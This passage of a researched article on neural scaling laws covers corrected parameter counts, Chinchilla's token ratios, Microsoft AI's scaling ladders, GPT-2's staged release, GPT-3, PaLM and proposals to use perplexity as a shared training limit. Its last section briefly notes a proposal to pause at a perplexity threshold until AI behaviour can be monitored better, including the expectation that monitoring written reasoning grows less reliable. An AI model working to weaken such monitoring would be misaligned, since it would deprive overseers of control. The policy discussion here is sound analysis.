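where *N* leaves out the embeddings. If *N* is 1 million, embeddings make up about 83 percent of the whole model. At 10 million they are about half, and at 1 billion less than 5 percent. A researcher who goes from 1 million to 1 billion by the 2020 count sees a thousandfold increase, but the whole model has grown only 182-fold. Pearce and Song used the DeepMind formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range, counted them the 2020 way, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

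The two explanations differ in how much they attribute to counting. Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete, because they used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song and identified the warmup problem, which Pearce and Song did not. In both accounts, the errors are worst in small models and fade as models grow, which made them hard to notice because the laws were meant to predict large models from small ones. The 2020 team made its most damaging choice because it gave cleaner curves.

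Pearce and Song also explained why the two papers report such different exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, while the DeepMind exponent, between 0.155 and 0.178 depending on the fit, applies only to the loss above its floor, *E*. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the loss above *E*. The 11 percent figure applies to the range the 2020 team measured and would shrink as the loss approached *E*.

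### How well the corrected rule has held up

The advice to increase text along with model size has held up, but the exact numbers are less certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the DeepMind paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that the choice of count made no meaningful difference to the results. Leaving the embeddings out of the count still matters a great deal. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which covers an unusual design whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, leaving them out moves the exponent from 0.556 to 0.748, much the same error as in 2020.

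Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted data from the DeepMind experiments with exponents fixed in advance and got about 36. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabola method also introduces error. It gives biased answers even on perfect artificial data, because the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the formula did. The paper estimated the cost of this error at 6.5 percent of the training budget, or $1.4 million.

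A 60 percent error wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute because loss changes slowly near the best size, which suggests that precision matters less than it might seem. Kaplan and colleagues had found this too. They estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute.

The formula itself may also need changing. It adds the effects of size and data separately, so more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than this allows. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power *k*:

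$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the DeepMind formula. Any other value links size and data, as the 2020 paper's combined formula did. For runs well beyond the fitted range, the new version cut the average error from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on the team's own models, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent on another group's. The two formulas' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differed by as much as 100-fold at the largest budgets, so even a formula with a small error in predicted loss can give a very different recommendation for how to train. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends replacing the formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss.

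### Scaling ladders at Microsoft AI

Developers also use scaling laws to choose between designs. According to its June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI tests each proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, because improvements in a small model often fade as compute grows. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines most of the other dimensions, so every model has roughly the same proportions.

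Within an experiment, the ratio of tokens to active parameters stays constant. The team then fits a curve to the existing design, called the baseline:

$$L = AC^{-\alpha} + E$$

Suppose a new design reaches a certain loss with 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the curve shows that the baseline would need 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The new design's efficiency gain is then 1.3. A gain below 1 means that the baseline is more efficient. The comparison can use either operations or training time, and the choice can change which design is more efficient.

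One test compared three designs using mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, alternates these layers with ordinary ones. The other two designs had experts in every layer, and one of them included a shared expert that every token uses.

| Experts in every layer | Efficiency gain, operations | Efficiency gain, training time |
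|---|---|---|
| Without a shared expert | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| With a shared expert | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The version with a shared expert was 3 percent better than the baseline when measured by operations. But it ran less efficiently on Microsoft's chips and would have needed about 22 percent more training time to reach the same loss, so the team kept the alternating layout. Sparse attention had the same issue in 2019, when it saved much more arithmetic than time. A different chip or better software could reverse the result, so the team normally counts operations and uses time when the existing hardware matters.

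This comparison used only the four smallest sizes on the ladder, up to 2.6 billion active parameters, so applying it to the full model still required extrapolation. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines another drawback of keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. If data always grows in step with size, a fit can't easily separate their effects. Such a ladder can rank two designs, but it is a poor guide to how much text a model should get. Microsoft AI trained its main model on more text per parameter than its design tests used, to get a smaller model that would be cheaper to run.

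### What a loss curve does not predict

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, where smooth overall figures don't show which technologies are behind it.

Part of the reason is that loss is an average. If one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 0.01 to 0.99, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with a different random start changes the loss by about 0.02, roughly 40 times as much.

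On tasks that need many correct steps, a steady improvement in prediction can look like the sudden appearance of an ability. If an answer consists of ten tokens and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the whole answer is right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per token, it is right about a third of the time.

Chinchilla's predicted loss was only about 2 percent below Gopher's, yet it did much better on most tests and worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Porian and colleagues noted that most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models as small as theirs, and called predicting them from small models an open problem.

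Microsoft AI nevertheless prefers loss to accuracy for everyday decisions during pretraining. Accuracy tests take more compute to run, and small differences in formatting can distort their results. A model may also have learned a fact but not yet how to answer a multiple-choice question about it. The team measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, such as worked solutions to graduate-level problems, and gives coding half the weight in the total. This makes loss a better guide to the skills the team wants, but the weights reflect the team's priorities, so a developer with different priorities could rank the same models differently.

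Loss is an even weaker guide to safety. A model lowers its loss by predicting whatever people wrote, including insults and dangerous instructions. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. They concluded that toxicity in this kind of test was largely independent of loss. How a finished model responds to a harmful request also depends on training after pretraining, which these scaling laws don't cover. Microsoft AI trained its model separately for helpfulness and safety, and tested the result with safety benchmarks and simulated attacks.

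## Large models from GPT-2 to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

Between 2019 and 2022 Child co-wrote the papers on the large language models GPT-2, GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. He then moved to companies that publish much less about who did what. Over the same period, developers first used their extra compute mainly to train bigger models and, after Chinchilla, to train on far more text.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

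OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, eleven months before the scaling-laws paper. Child is the third of six authors on the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, after Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI trained the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

At the time, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to each task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples. The GPT-2 team skipped that step. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article and let the model continue. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The model did better on CoQA, which tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage. It scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four older systems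 that had all trained on the test's 127,000 or so examples. On factual questions without a passage, it got about 4 percent right.

OpenAI at first released only a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, so that it had time to study the effects of each.

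Many researchers objected that they couldn't check OpenAI's results without the model, and some thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others argued that the delay would achieve little because the method was public. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

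When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its research partners, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's detector recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to delay the release, since the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

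Child seems to have taken no public part in this debate. OpenAI's report on the release does not list him as an author, and no statement by him about it is known.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. For comparison, the team also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, and used 300 billion tokens for each of the eight models. The team sampled more often from sources it considered higher quality, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered web crawl.

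The paper's main subject was few-shot learning. A prompt might read "house → maison, bread → pain, cheese →". The most likely continuation is "fromage", because the examples show that the task is to translate into French. The next prompt can set a different task. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once.

The table compares GPT-3 with the best earlier results, mostly from systems trained specifically for the task. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

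| | Best earlier result | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

Examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the previous record holder, a 17-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

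Performance on some tasks hardly improved. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models scored close to chance.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. They tried to remove the test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that this had little effect on most scores, and they marked or withheld the results they doubted.

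Researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). GPT-3's design differed little from GPT-2's. The main change was that layers with full attention alternated with layers whose attention was limited to nearby tokens, an arrangement similar to the Sparse Transformer's.

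The GPT-3 paper's contribution note credits Child and Scott Gray with the sparse transformer, and Child and Mark Chen with an early version of the "model-parallel strategy", which splits the model across chips. The work on splitting the model may have mattered more. GPT-3 represents each token by 12,288 numbers, and in a model that wide, with inputs this short, comparing positions takes only about 1 to 3 percent of the arithmetic, so sparse layers can't have reduced the total much. But the model had to be split, because its parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each and the largest version of the chip OpenAI used held 32 GB.

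### Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM

Megatron-Turing NLG, the NVIDIA and Microsoft model, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. Training also has to store the corrections to the parameters and some running averages, which brought the total to more than 10 terabytes. Smith and colleagues divided the work in three ways:

- Within a server, eight chips shared each matrix multiplication. They had to exchange results constantly, so this only worked over the fast links inside one machine.
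- Across servers, the 105 layers formed a chain of 35 stages. Each stage processed its three layers and passed the result on.
- One complete copy of the model therefore took 280 chips. Several copies trained on different text and combined their corrections after each batch.

The last stages of the chain are idle at the start of each batch, until the text reaches them. They are idle again at the end, because the corrections are calculated backward through the chain and the first stages finish last. With more copies, each gets a smaller share of the batch, so the idle time takes up more of the total. Each chip performed about 126 trillion operations per second when 2,240 chips were used, but 113 trillion when 3,360 were used.

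The new model was three times the size of GPT-3, but the gain was small. It scored 87.2 percent on LAMBADA in the few-shot setting, less than a point higher than GPT-3. A possible reason is that the extra size, combined with slightly less training text, did little to reduce the loss. The Chinchilla formula predicts a drop of only about 0.013.

Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. It used 6,144 of its own chips, divided into two groups that each held a full copy of the model. Fast connections within each group let the team avoid splitting the model into a chain of stages. Training PaLM used about 46 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, while its developers put the figure for Megatron-Turing NLG at about 30 percent.

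Child is the twelfth of 20 authors on the Megatron-Turing paper and one of more than 60 on the PaLM paper. The author lists alone don't show what he worked on.

The PaLM team also reported that some abilities appeared abruptly. They trained models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and used the two smaller ones to project the largest one's scores on 150 BIG-bench tasks. On about a quarter of the tasks, the largest model beat the projection by more than 10 points. When asked to match a short story to a proverb, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 25 percent and the largest scored 87 percent. GPT-3 had shown a similar jump in arithmetic. Its 13-billion-parameter version got less than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, and the full model got about 80 percent.

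Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. When they scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by their distance from the correct answer, instead of as right or wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that over 92 percent of the abrupt gains claimed on BIG-bench involved two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The proverb task is multiple choice, so a model gets no credit for giving the right proverb a higher probability until it ranks that proverb first.

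This is a good explanation, and PaLM's projections were weak anyway because each was based on two models. But a person who needs a correct sum cares about the all-or-nothing score. A smoother metric helps with forecasting only if developers know in advance which metric to track and what score the task requires.

### Inflection's models

Inflection AI described its models in short memos. The first, in June 2023, called Inflection-1 the best model trained with no more compute than PaLM and reported a score of 72.7 percent on MMLU. A forum post from that year, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, said Inflection-1's results were similar to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. One commenter complained that the memo was little more than benchmark results with a few paragraphs of explanation.

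Inflection-2 followed in November. The company said it had trained the model on 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four times the compute of PaLM. It reported better results than Google's newer PaLM 2 on most of the tests it chose, though GPT-4 was ahead. The memos don't give either model's size or amount of training text. Child was on the founding team, but no known public account describes his work on these models.

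### Why later models train on more text

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 80 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 NVIDIA chips.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
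| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| MAI-Base-1 | about 35 billion active | about 30 trillion | about 860 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion active | 50 trillion | 625 |

Training MAI-Base-2 took about 76 times as much compute as training GPT-3, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, even though MAI-Base-2 uses fewer than half as many parameters for each token.

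Chinchilla explains the move from about 1 token per parameter to 20, but not to several hundred. The main reason for the rest is probably the cost of using a model after training. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the total compute over a model's lifetime is roughly

$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{use}}$$

Chinchilla's rule minimizes only training compute. According to the DeepMind formula, matching Chinchilla's loss with a model a quarter of its size takes 4.8 times as much text, or about 380 tokens per parameter, and 19 percent more training compute. But the smaller model needs only a quarter as much compute to process each token, so it uses less compute overall after processing about 1.1 trillion tokens in use, which a popular chatbot can do quickly. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula was fitted to much lower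 ratios of tokens to parameters.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to prefer a smaller model. In this later stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. It has to generate a great deal of text, which takes less compute with a smaller model.

The ratios for the two Microsoft models also use only active parameters. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters lowers MAI-Base-2's ratio to 18 tokens per parameter. Neither ratio is directly comparable with Chinchilla's, because Chinchilla uses every parameter for every token.

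Training this long requires a huge amount of text. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI processed about 1.2 trillion web pages from its own crawl and kept roughly 4.6 billion general English pages after removing duplicates and low-quality material. It also collected 7.4 trillion tokens of code, about 25 times the total number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on.

Child's part in both Microsoft models is undocumented. The June report on MAI-Thinking-1 cites the GPT-2 and Megatron-Turing papers, but this shows only that the report drew on his earlier work.

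### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards and help decide when developers should hold back (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A log-perplexity of 0.82 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

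Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone was a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method he expected to become less reliable.

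He also published scores for 13 OpenAI models, measured on private code from the company. In *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, Faisal (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced mathematical breakthroughs. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

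The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from training after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted it.

Microsoft replied the same day. Suleyman supported the transparency initiative and, with OpenAI's permission, reported results on the same private code of 0.878 for MAI-Base-1 and 0.819 for MAI-Base-2. He said MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In October he had made a stronger claim to employees, that it outperformed OpenAI's model with a quarter of the training compute, though the two comparisons may have used different tests. Suleyman's quoted commitment was to share measurements, and he didn't name a level at which Microsoft would stop,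 though Faisal treats the reply as support for shared limits.

Microsoft could compare its scores directly with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Other companies use different tokenizers. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800. A second model with the same total loss over 1,300 tokens would score 0.62 and would appear to have passed Pachocki's window without predicting the file any better. Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte instead, the unit Child used for his image models. That corrects for the tokenizer, but companies would still have to agree on a common test set.

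Training after pretraining is a harder problem. Jared Kaplan, Child's former co-author and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models whose parameters anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would hold, especially if a cap led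 developers to put all their effort into later training.
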